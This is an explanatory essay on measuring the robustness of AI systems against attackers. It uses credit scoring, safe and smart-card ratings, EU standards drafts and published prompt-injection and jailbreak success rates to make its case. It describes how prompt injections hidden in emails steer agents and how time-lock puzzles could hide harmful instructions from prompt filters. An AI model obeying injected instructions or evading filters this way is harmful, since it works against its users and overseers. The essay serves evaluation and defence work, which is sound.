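A suitable set is also hard to define for text. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate that measures changes by the number of edits, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a letter. Changing "barmaid" to "hospitality supervisor" takes at least 15 edits, although both describe the same woman's job. Deleting "not" and a space from "has not defaulted" takes four and reverses the meaning. A radius large enough to cover the change of job title would therefore require the system to give the same output whether or not she has defaulted.

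*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies language models against changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms, using a form of smoothing that filters altered prompts by meaning. This is closer to what people actually do, but the guarantee then depends partly on what the filter treats as equivalent. Certification is also harder because attention, the mechanism at the core of most language models, has no Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based model with certificates comparable to those of the best image networks.

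Sets are even harder to write down for AI agents, because an agent reads web pages, files and replies from other software as well as its user's messages. Its actions at one step also affect what it reads at the next. A lender could list every permitted value on a form, but not every conversation a customer might have with an agent.

Robustness is easier to guarantee for forms because their fields have limits, and a provider can sometimes guarantee the exact property that matters. If the model never receives the job title, rewording it cannot turn a refusal into an approval. This global guarantee requires no verification software, but the model loses any useful information in honestly reported job titles.

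### Guarantees about the direction of a score

A provider can keep an input field and still control its effect. A credit score is monotone in debt if, with everything else unchanged, a higher stated debt never raises it. If s(d, z) is the score of someone with debt d and other details z, this means that s(d, z) ≥ s(d′, z) whenever d ≤ d′, for every z. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) gives this kind of definition for credit scoring. The condition applies across the whole input domain, whereas a robustness radius covers only inputs close to one applicant's.

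Credit providers already use such guarantees. According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), the standard approach is to add up many small decision trees and enforce the chosen direction of each input's effect while building them. If no tree gives a better score for more debt, neither does their sum. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) explains that developers of neural networks can either choose a design that is always monotone or verify a network after training. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness, so building the property in saves a lot of work.

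A monotonicity guarantee removes some absurd ways to raise a score. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) describes a model that could give customers better scores when their payments were longer overdue. A customer who was slightly late would then have a reason to wait before paying. In that paper's credit test, transparent models that met the monotonicity requirements were about as accurate as the others. Monotonicity does not guarantee fairness, as *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out, because it fixes the direction of an effect but not the error rates for different groups.

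A monotonicity guarantee also doesn't stop false statements. An applicant with €8,000 of debt who states €3,000 will get a score at least as good as the true figure would give. Monotonicity may even help the liar, who knows which way to change the figure and can find the highest debt that passes by repeatedly halving the range. To prevent this, the bank has to check the debt against a credit register or bank statements. The applicant can then no longer choose that input, and the guarantee ensures that taking on more debt never improves the score.

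### Limits for language models

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a particular mathematical model of how prompts affect behaviour, that training can't give a guarantee over all prompts if it only makes an unwanted behaviour less likely. Some prompts can still trigger the behaviour, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. The proof doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, but a finite test can't show that its probability is zero.

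*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that screen prompts before a model receives them. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to open. An attacker puts a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle, but a much faster filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

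The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that there is a large variety of innocent prompts. The proof also shows only that a model with this weakness exists, and Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that security flaws have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Two further proofs allow a more powerful filter but require the model to cooperate with the attacker through cryptographic keys.

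Ball and colleagues also prove that for any model, there is a similar one whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can distinguish from the original's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof again requires time-lock puzzles, and a kind of harm that is difficult to recognise. They conclude from these results that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

That conclusion is too broad for products with restricted inputs or outputs. If customers can only choose from 50 fixed questions, the product doesn't accept the large variety of innocent prompts that the main theorem requires. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, a lender could let customers write whatever they like to an AI agent and use a simple rule to block every loan offer above €15,000. If the rule works correctly and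 the agent can't bypass it, no prompt can produce a larger loan, although customers may still talk the agent into smaller loans that it should refuse.

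## Robustness against a stated attacker

A bank needs to know how often certain people would succeed, such as applicants with five attempts and no inside information, though it may not need a proof about every possible form. To measure that success rate, the provider first has to describe these people in a threat model, which states an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

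The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. One attacker on the hypothetical credit-scoring system wants any loan that the bank should refuse, while another wants such a loan for exactly €15,000. The second will fail more often, so a provider could make its system look more robust by testing only against the narrower goal.

Attackers differ in what they know. A first-time applicant knows only the questions on the form. A broker may know which job titles passed last year, and a former employee may know the approval threshold.

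Access covers the inputs an attacker can change and the outputs they can see. An applicant has little access if the system reads their debts from a credit register and never shows them a score, while someone with a copy of the software has the most.

The attack budget is the limit on the attempts, time, skill or money that the attacker may use. A bank can compare a budget such as "five applications in a month, by someone with no technical training" with its own rules.

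Threat-model-relative robustness measures how often the described attacker succeeds. The rate means little if the description omits any of its four parts. "3% of attackers succeed" could refer to applicants with one attempt each or to professional fraudsters with a thousand. The provider normally chooses the threat model, although standards such as the draft prEN 18282 may fix some assumptions about attackers.

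### Success as a curve

For a threat model T, let A(b) be the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds with a budget of at most b. In the credit example, a target is an application that the bank should refuse, and b is the number of versions the applicant may submit. A(b) never falls as b grows, because anyone who succeeds within five attempts has also succeeded within ten. The repeated-attempt formula gives A(b) only for attackers who guess independently, so the provider has to measure it for attackers who learn from refusals.

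The ranking of two systems can change along the curve. Suppose System A shows applicants only a yes or no and takes their debts from a credit register, but always wrongly approves a certain group of self-employed people. System B performs better on a first attempt, but it shows applicants their score. The figures below are invented.

| Attempts allowed | System A: attackers who succeed | System B: attackers who succeed |
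|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 4% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% |
| 100 | 9% | 60% |

A provider that declared only the first row could truthfully present System B as four times as robust as System A, even though attackers succeed against System B more than six times as often at 100 attempts.

Which system is the better purchase depends on how many attempts people make. Suppose that, of the applicants who deserve refusal, 90% try once, 9% try up to five times and 1% try up to 100 times. System A then wrongly approves 0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 3% + 0.01 × 9% = 2.2% of them, and System B wrongly approves 1.4%. System B is still the better choice, even though it wrongly approves 60% of those who try up to 100 times. If that group grew to 5% and the group that tries once fell to 86%, System A would wrongly approve 2.4% and System B 3.8%. With these figures, System A becomes the better choice once about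 2.4% of the applicants try up to 100 times. A bank could estimate that share from its own records, but it could only do this calculation if the provider had supplied more than one point on the curve.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

A provider measures the curve by having someone attack the system. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but the tester may fail to find weaknesses that exist. Apart from sampling error and scoring mistakes, the measured curve is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker with the same goal, knowledge, access and budget could achieve.

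Suppose testers with 20 attempts per target succeed on 15% of 400 targets. The 95% confidence interval is about 11.5% to 18.5%. Testing 40,000 targets would make the interval much narrower, but a more skilful tester might still succeed on 40%.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, have repeatedly defeated published defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

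A buyer would therefore want to know not only that a test was "adaptive" but also who attacked, how long they had, and whether they were still finding new failures when they stopped. If the attack success rate was still rising at the last attempt, the test ended because the budget ran out.

A measured rate can still be higher than the rate in ordinary use. Testers often know more about the system than real attackers do and have less reason to fear being caught. A bank that expects mostly casual applicants may see far fewer wrong approvals than the test found. The measured rate is a lower bound for the attacker in the threat model, who may be much more capable than the average applicant.

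### Safes, tools and minutes

Other industries have long rated products by attacker effort. Safe makers declare how long a safe resists a given set of tools, because they can't promise that nobody will ever get in. Under UL 687, the burglary standard of the American testing company Underwriters Laboratories, a safe rated TL-15 must withstand 15 minutes of work with common hand tools, drills and portable electric tools. TL-30 requires 30 minutes against a longer list of tools, and TRTL-30 adds cutting torches.

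Under the standard, a TL-15 attack succeeds if the testers open the door or cut a hole of six square inches (about 39 square centimetres) through the door or front. The clock runs only while tools are working on the safe, so a 15-minute test can take much longer than 15 minutes.

The European safe standard, EN 1143-1, combines tools and time in one number. Each tool has a fixed value and a coefficient for each minute of use, and the testers calculate

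resistance = sum of (minutes × coefficient) + sum of fixed values.

Five minutes with a powerful tool adds more to the attacker's total than five minutes with a simple one. The safe's grade depends on the lowest total the testers need to get in, and the standard sets separate requirements for getting a hand inside and for opening the safe fully.

Such ratings work because buyers can compare them with something they control. If guards arrive 10 minutes after an alarm, a safe that resists attack for 15 minutes is useful. A burglar also has to be in the room and can't try a thousand copies of the safe in one night. Like the owner with guards, a bank that caps applications at five limits the attacker's budget.

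The ratings have failed when burglars could use a different attack from the one the testers timed. TL-15 and TL-30 cover only the door and front, so a burglar who can reach the back may have an easier job. Underwriters Laboratories marks safes tested on all six sides with "X6". In 2025 the security researchers Mark Omo and James Rowley showed they could open several brands of safe in seconds through weaknesses in a common electronic lock. Locks have their own standards, and the time a safe resists a drill does not measure how secure its lock's software is.

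### Points for attacker effort

Common Criteria is an international scheme for assessing the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. Its evaluation manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, gives each successful attack points for the effort it takes, and the total measures attack potential. Version 3.1 uses the following scale.

| Factor | Lowest effort | Examples of higher effort |
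|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4; more than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; several custom-built tools: 9 |

An attack scores 21 points if it takes an expert (6), a month (4), restricted information (3), moderately difficult access (4) and specialised equipment (4). If that is the easiest attack on a product, the product resists attackers with "moderate" attack potential. A product whose easiest attack scores below 10 gets no rating. The hypothetical bar worker who changes her job title would score zero on every factor, because she needs only an evening, a public form and a phone, with no training or secret information.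 A bank would see the risk more clearly from that zero than from an average error rate of 2%.

The scale works partly because evaluators share it, and because one easy attack is enough to keep the rating low. It also lets evaluators compare very different attacks. But the points depend on judgement, so two evaluators may disagree about who counts as an expert. They may also miss the easiest attack.

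In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues exposed a weakness in encryption keys generated by certified chips. Hundreds of thousands of Estonian identity cards contained the chips, and Estonia suspended the cards' certificates. Evaluators had examined the chips at a demanding level of the certification scheme, but nobody had scored the easiest attack.

An attack may also take months to discover but minutes to repeat. The scheme's guidance for smart cards therefore gives separate points for identifying an attack and for exploiting it. Credit scoring needs the same distinction. A broker might spend three weeks finding a wording that passes, but the next applicant only has to copy it. A single figure in hours, based on the broker's effort, would make the system look far more robust against later applicants than it is.

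### A separate rate for each kind of fake

Biometric systems raise the question of how to combine results for different attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing resistance to biometric spoofing, covers fakes presented to a sensor, such as a photograph held up to a camera. It groups fakes made in the same way into a species. For each one, testers report the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of fakes that the system accepts as genuine:

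APCER = fakes of that species accepted / fakes of that species presented.

Suppose a face scanner accepts none of 150 printed photographs, 3 of 150 video replays and 45 of 150 masks. The rates are 0%, 2% and 30%, and the pooled rate is 10.7%. If the tester had used 1,200 photographs instead of 150, and the scanner still accepted none, the pooled rate would fall to 3.2%. An attacker who can buy a mask would still have a 30% chance of being accepted. Under the standard, a report that summarises the attack types at a given level of attack potential uses the highest rate among them.

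The standard also requires testers to measure how often the system rejects genuine people, an error not included in the hypothetical credit provider's 2%.

A credit provider could likewise report separate rates for reworded job titles, omitted debts and overstated incomes, alongside the rate of wrong refusals. A bank that verifies income could then ignore the rate for overstated incomes.

Reporting a separate rate for each type of attack reveals the worst type only if the tester included it. The standard doesn't set a general pass mark or fix one list of fakes for every product, so a laboratory that omits good masks will report a lower maximum rate. The standard also covers only attacks presented to the sensor. An attacker who feeds false video directly into the software bypasses that test, and European standardisers published a separate specification for such attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

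### What AI developers measure

AI developers now publish success rates for several budgets in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Many of these rates are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The victim is usually the agent's user, who never sees the instruction.

*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, reports that attacks on the November 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The security firm Gray Swan ran the benchmark, using attacks that the article describes as very strong. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the hundredth attempt, so the model probably resisted some attacks consistently.

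The rates for newer models are much lower. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust of the other developers' models. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, choosing attacks from its public competitions that had worked across several models.

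The 1.0% figure combines three kinds of task. When the agent operated a screen, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time with 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the agent used other software tools. A company that wants an agent to operate screens should therefore use the 4.1% figure in its planning. The comparison between developers is also imperfect, because Anthropic's models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while the others ran with whatever safeguards their public versions had.

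These attackers did not learn from the model's answers, because Gray Swan had collected the attacks beforehand. Anthropic warns that fixed tests like this can give a false sense of security, and also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

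The table shows results with extended thinking turned on and no extra protection against prompt injection. "Attempts" is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and "scenarios" counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
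| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked considerably more robust than Fable 5.1 in the first test, but less robust in the second, which used a more skilled attacker and the same number of scenarios and attempts. If Anthropic had stopped after the first test, it could have accurately declared a rate of 2.68% for Opus 5, and a buyer might have expected the same rate from any attacker with 200 attempts.

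When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in both coding tests came through that older model. None succeeded among the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 in the first test and 2,826 in the second. The percentage therefore applies to the models and filters together, and a change to the filter could alter it. Because the filter selected the requests it blocked, the results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted those requests.

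Anthropic tested an additional safeguard that inspects what the agent reads. It cut the stronger attacker's per-attempt success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the safeguard. The safeguard is therefore valuable if the bank's agent shuts down after one suspicious message, but it offers little protection if an attacker can send 200 messages unnoticed.

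Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact task in advance and repeated attempts make detection more likely. For these reasons, 38 of 40 is probably too pessimistic for many users. But they are less reassuring when an attacker can buy the product and practise on it.

Results for the same model vary with the product around it. VentureBeat compares two tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A provider that built a loan assistant on this model would need to test the assistant itself rather than rely on the results of either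 test.

Other developers sometimes give a single rate. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but 8.5% of requests still get through, and the rate does not show how much effort an attacker needs unless OpenAI also reports the number of attempts.

### Public competitions and expert hours

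A competition can bring in far more attackers than a developer employs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Gray Swan organised with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. A prize pool of $40,000 attracted 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

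Under the threat model, a participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, could see the preceding conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for. The agent then worked for a single turn, so the attacker couldn't reply to it. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to pass two checks. Software verified that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the agent's final message, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. Where both checks applied, the success rate therefore excluded attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action but mentioned it afterwards.

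Participants made 8,648 successful attacks. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the main competition's 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition closed.

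The per-attempt rate's denominator includes every attempt, even exploratory ones that the participant never submitted for judging. A person who tried 50 drafts and submitted the one that worked would contribute a 2% success rate, despite reaching their goal. If that person were applying to a bank, the bank's loss figures would count the attack as a complete success.

The rates Dziemian and colleagues report are better read as what their participants achieved under generous conditions than as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. They call the rates an upper bound because real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the agent's tools. Better-informed attackers should do better than poorly informed ones, but these participants may not have used their information as well as anyone could. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a few more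 might have raised the rates.

Opus 4.5's results also show how much the selection of attacks matters. The attack success rate was 0.5% across all attempts in the competition. When Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded on the various models and ran them again, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. In Gray Swan's earlier benchmark of very strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% on the first attempt. If a declaration didn't specify the set of attacks, its rate for the same model could fall anywhere in this ninefold range.

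The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also measures effort in hours. It compares how long the institute's experts needed to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, meaning jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests. They needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This is the closest AI equivalent of a safe's working time, and it shows that safeguards can make an attacker's job much harder. But people who test safes repeat the attack on each new safe, whereas a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take the next person seconds to use, so the figure measures only the time needed to find it.

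### How ratings age

A safe rated to resist attack for 15 minutes will probably still do so six months later, but an AI system's rating can go out of date faster, partly because people share successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Discovering such a method may take great skill, but once it is published, a layperson can use it, which lowers the system's rating on a scale like that of Common Criteria.

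Sharing attacks with developers can also inflate a score. Developers in the competition received the attacks on their own models, which they can use to improve later ones. This protects users against known attacks, but a low success rate for similar attacks may then partly reflect preparation for the test. Anthropic recognises that scores can also be distorted downward, because models that participants attacked directly tend to do worse on a benchmark built from attacks that fit them. It therefore reports only on models that were not in those competitions.

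Updates change the system that a robustness figure describes. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the same selected attacks on Google's models, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Smaller changes, such as a new default setting, also matter. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default had changed. Under the stronger coding attacker, that setting moved the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%. The product may also have a successor by the time a deployer reads a careful test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, about two months after the figures for Fable 5.1.

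Common Criteria certifies a specific version of a product, and certificates under the EU scheme based on it normally last no more than five years. That would be far too long for the AI systems in these tests. A rating could name the version, the date and the attacker, and lapse when the provider changes the model or its filters. Frequent retesting is expensive, but a provider that already uses an automated attacker could run it again with each update.

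Attacker labour is also getting cheaper. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost per success at about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended.

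The cost of a failed attempt may fall even faster. According to The Decoder, a run of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheaper model that rarely succeeds may not cost less per success, but an attacker with a fixed budget can now afford many more attempts.

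The institute's result shows why a budget in euros or expert hours can go out of date while the system stays the same. In the invented example, an attacker with €20 can make five attempts on System B at €4 each, with a 4% chance of success. If software cuts the cost to 20 cents per attempt, the same €20 buys 100 attempts and the chance rises to 60%. The institute's result concerned networks, not inputs to a classifier, so it does not show what finding a failing loan application would cost.

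## What European standards and official guidance tell providers to measure

CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations writing the European standards for high-risk AI systems, have not finished those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers therefore have no equivalent yet of the standard for safes, which specifies the tools and timing of the test so that makers can declare how many minutes a safe withstands. For now, providers can use international documents and guidance from national authorities, which differ on what to measure.

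### Unfinished European standards

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. A first standard came out in October 2026, but it covers AI providers' quality management. The hypothetical credit-scoring provider still has no harmonised standard for measuring its 2%.

The plan for accuracy and robustness has also changed. In December 2025 the Spanish authorities still expected a single draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, to cover both. The German standards institute, DIN, now lists two projects under its *AI trustworthiness framework*, part 4 on accuracy and part 5 on robustness. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and neither project's record gives a reason for the split.

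That start date leaves sixteen months until the duty to declare takes effect for Annex III systems. The drafters may be able to reuse text from the joint document, but they still have to collect comments and agree on a final version, which the EU must then cite in the Official Journal. If the accuracy standard is ready first, providers may have an official method for the accuracy level they declare but not for the robustness level.

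CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so that part is unlikely to list the ways loan applicants revise a form.

Separate documents could also mean that no provider has to measure how often refused applicants succeed on a second attempt. If an applicant changes a job title and applies again, the accuracy drafters could treat this as a robustness issue because the input has changed. The robustness drafters could call it an attack and leave it to the cybersecurity standard, which a different working group is writing. That group could decide that an applicant who tells the truth is not an attacker, and leave the case out as well.

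Outsiders have trouble checking whether the drafters have noticed such gaps. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards are drafted.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC put its draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 *Artificial intelligence*, out for comment in May 2026. A catalogue lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. The introduction, list of contents and most of the definitions are free to read, but the requirements are in the paid text.

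The free part of the standard shows that a system could meet it even though some attacks on the system succeed, so meeting it doesn't guarantee worst-case robustness. One of its principles is that the standard "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Another allows a provider to replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with an alternative, if the provider justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

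Judging by its headings, the standard seems to call for measuring robustness against a stated attacker. The clause on adversarial testing has subclauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and "attacker knowledge assumptions". No heading mentions the other parts of a threat model (goal, access and budget), though the subclause on test design may cover them. If it doesn't, two providers could make the same assumptions about attacker knowledge and both follow the standard, even if one allowed the attacker five attempts and the other allowed five thousand.

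Another clause sets acceptance criteria, which determine when a test result is good enough. Both it and the next clause, on documentation, start on page 39 of the draft, so it is less than a page long. That is enough space to explain how providers should set their own limits, but hardly enough to fix a maximum attack success rate for every kind of product.

For a bank, the most important clause may be the one on instructions for use. The headings do not show whether it requires the attack success rate, along with the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts on which that rate is based, or only a list of protective measures.

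### Small perturbations and other attacks

The draft's definitions are free to read, and they influence what testers look for. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It gives the example of artificial noise that misleads image recognition.

This definition fits altered pixels much better than loan applications. It leaves out a heavily overstated income, and it doesn't specify whether the size of a change to a job title depends on spelling or meaning. It also works poorly for unaltered inputs. If a broker searches genuine past applications for one that the system wrongly approves, there is no original to compare it with.

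The draft uses a wider term, model evasion, for attacks in which someone "is able to alter correct behaviour" of a system on specific inputs or classes of inputs. The definition doesn't limit the size of the change to the input, so it could include the overstated income. But it covers only attacks, which the draft defines as attempts to harm, steal or alter an asset or to use it without authorisation. The bar worker who truthfully rewords her job title does none of these things in the ordinary sense. For AI agents, the draft also defines direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system instructions that conflict with its intended use. That definition fits a customer who persuades a lending agent to grant a loan, whatever the size of the change.

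Among the published definitions, only the one for model theft mentions repeated attempts. It describes an attacker who copies a model by submitting "potentially repeated" inputs and observing the outputs. The drafters therefore recognise that people can learn from a series of answers, but they mention this only as a way to steal a model, not to find an input that fails.

Like the Act, the draft is ambiguous about who counts as an attacker. Its introduction refers to "unauthorized third parties", while its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties". But the introduction also says that providers should take foreseeable misuse into account, which helps a bank mainly concerned about misuse by its own customers.

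Two other details favour the bank. The draft covers organisational as well as technical solutions, so a rule that staff must phone anyone who applies three times in a week could count towards cybersecurity. It is doubtful that such a rule would count under the wording of Article 15(5). A note on risk also includes harm to an organisation, which could cover money that a bank loses on wrongly approved loans, unlike the Act's rules on misuse. But the draft lets providers express probability in general terms as well as in numbers, so a risk assessment might describe that loss as "unlikely" and give no rate.

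### Robustness "under any circumstances"

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025). CEN and CENELEC have adopted Part 1, but it isn't one of the Act's harmonised standards.

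"Any circumstances" sounds like a worst-case guarantee, but "level of performance" usually means an average. Part 1 includes statistical methods under which a system is robust if its performance drops only a little when testers disturb the inputs. These two readings can lead to very different conclusions about the same system.

Suppose the credit provider makes a small random change to each of its 10,000 test applications. The system now approves 100 of the 9,800 applications it refused before and refuses 70 of the 200 it approved. Wrong approvals rise from 200 to 230, or from 2% to 2.3%, which a provider could fairly call a small drop in performance. But an applicant who can submit both versions gets the loan if either one passes, so 300 applicants, or 3%, would get one. The 2.3% figure understates this risk because the 70 new refusals offset some of the new approvals, even though those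 70 applicants could still get the loan with their original applications.

Part 1 also describes formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement. Part 2 covers only formal methods. It explains how to select, apply and manage them to prove robustness properties, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a catalogue entry from January 2023. Such a proof is a worst-case result for the inputs it covers. The entry lists a project to adopt Part 2 unchanged as a European standard, but Tamponi and colleagues found in 2025 that this had not happened.

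Part 3, still a draft, concerns statistical methods. Tamponi and colleagues expect it to cover both adversarial robustness and changes in the population of inputs. A statistical test for population changes naturally gives an average. The result of an adversarial test also depends on how hard the testers try, so Part 3 would need to require providers to report, with each rate, how many attempts the testers made and how skilled they were.

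All three parts are about neural networks, so they exclude many credit-scoring systems. A provider whose system adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees can use the general approach, but would have to work out how much of the detail applies.

### The Spanish accuracy guide

Spain's supervisory agency for AI has published more practical guides, which are dated December 2025 and are not binding. It wrote them for a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out the Act's requirements under official supervision. Their examples include a system that estimates whether a report to the police is false and another that ranks employees for promotion.

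In its guide to accuracy, AESIA (2025) keeps the usual machine-learning definition of accuracy, but tells providers to choose metrics that suit the system's purpose and risks. For the police system, the example uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen false report a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 1 means the system always ranks the pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

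This metric is an average over pairs of reports, and it doesn't depend on the score at which the police start to treat a report as false. AESIA considers classing a true report as false especially serious, but the area under the curve doesn't show how often that happens. The example therefore also includes a confusion matrix, which counts each type of correct and incorrect answer.

In the example, these figures come from a sample in which every Spanish territory contributes an equal share of the reports, so that large populations don't dominate. This may help the system learn from small provinces, but the average error rate over such a sample is not the error rate for the country. If the system is wrong on 1% of reports in a province with 90,000 reports a year and 5% in one with 10,000, the equal sample gives an error rate of 3%, while the rate across all the reports is 1.4%.

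The example's provider computes a digital fingerprint of each text and removes exact matches to keep test reports out of the training data. A reworded copy has a different fingerprint, so the same complaint can still appear in both the training and test sets. This overlap makes the test easier than it should be, and it does not show how the system handles a text that someone has revised after seeing the result.

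AESIA is more demanding about documentation. Under Annex IV of the Act, providers must document the expected level of accuracy. AESIA interprets this as the achieved and expected levels "under real operating conditions", with error margins and known limitations. It also recommends a model card, a short standard description of a model, that gives the reasons for each metric and decision threshold and the method for estimating uncertainty. A credit provider measuring accuracy under real operating conditions would have to include people who apply twice. Its figure would then cover the right population, although it would still be an average.

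### Random words in a police report

AESIA's companion guide on robustness (2025) uses the police system as its example again. The provider worries that particular keywords might make the system misclassify a report, so it takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each with random ones from a large list of Spanish words, and studies how much the system's answers change.

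To see what this test can miss, suppose that any one of five words makes the system accept a false report as true, wherever the word appears. The provider has 1,000 false reports of 200 words each and makes ten variants of every report. Each variant contains ten random replacements from a list of 20,000 words. The chance that at least one of the ten is among the five is

1 − (1 − 5/20,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.25%.

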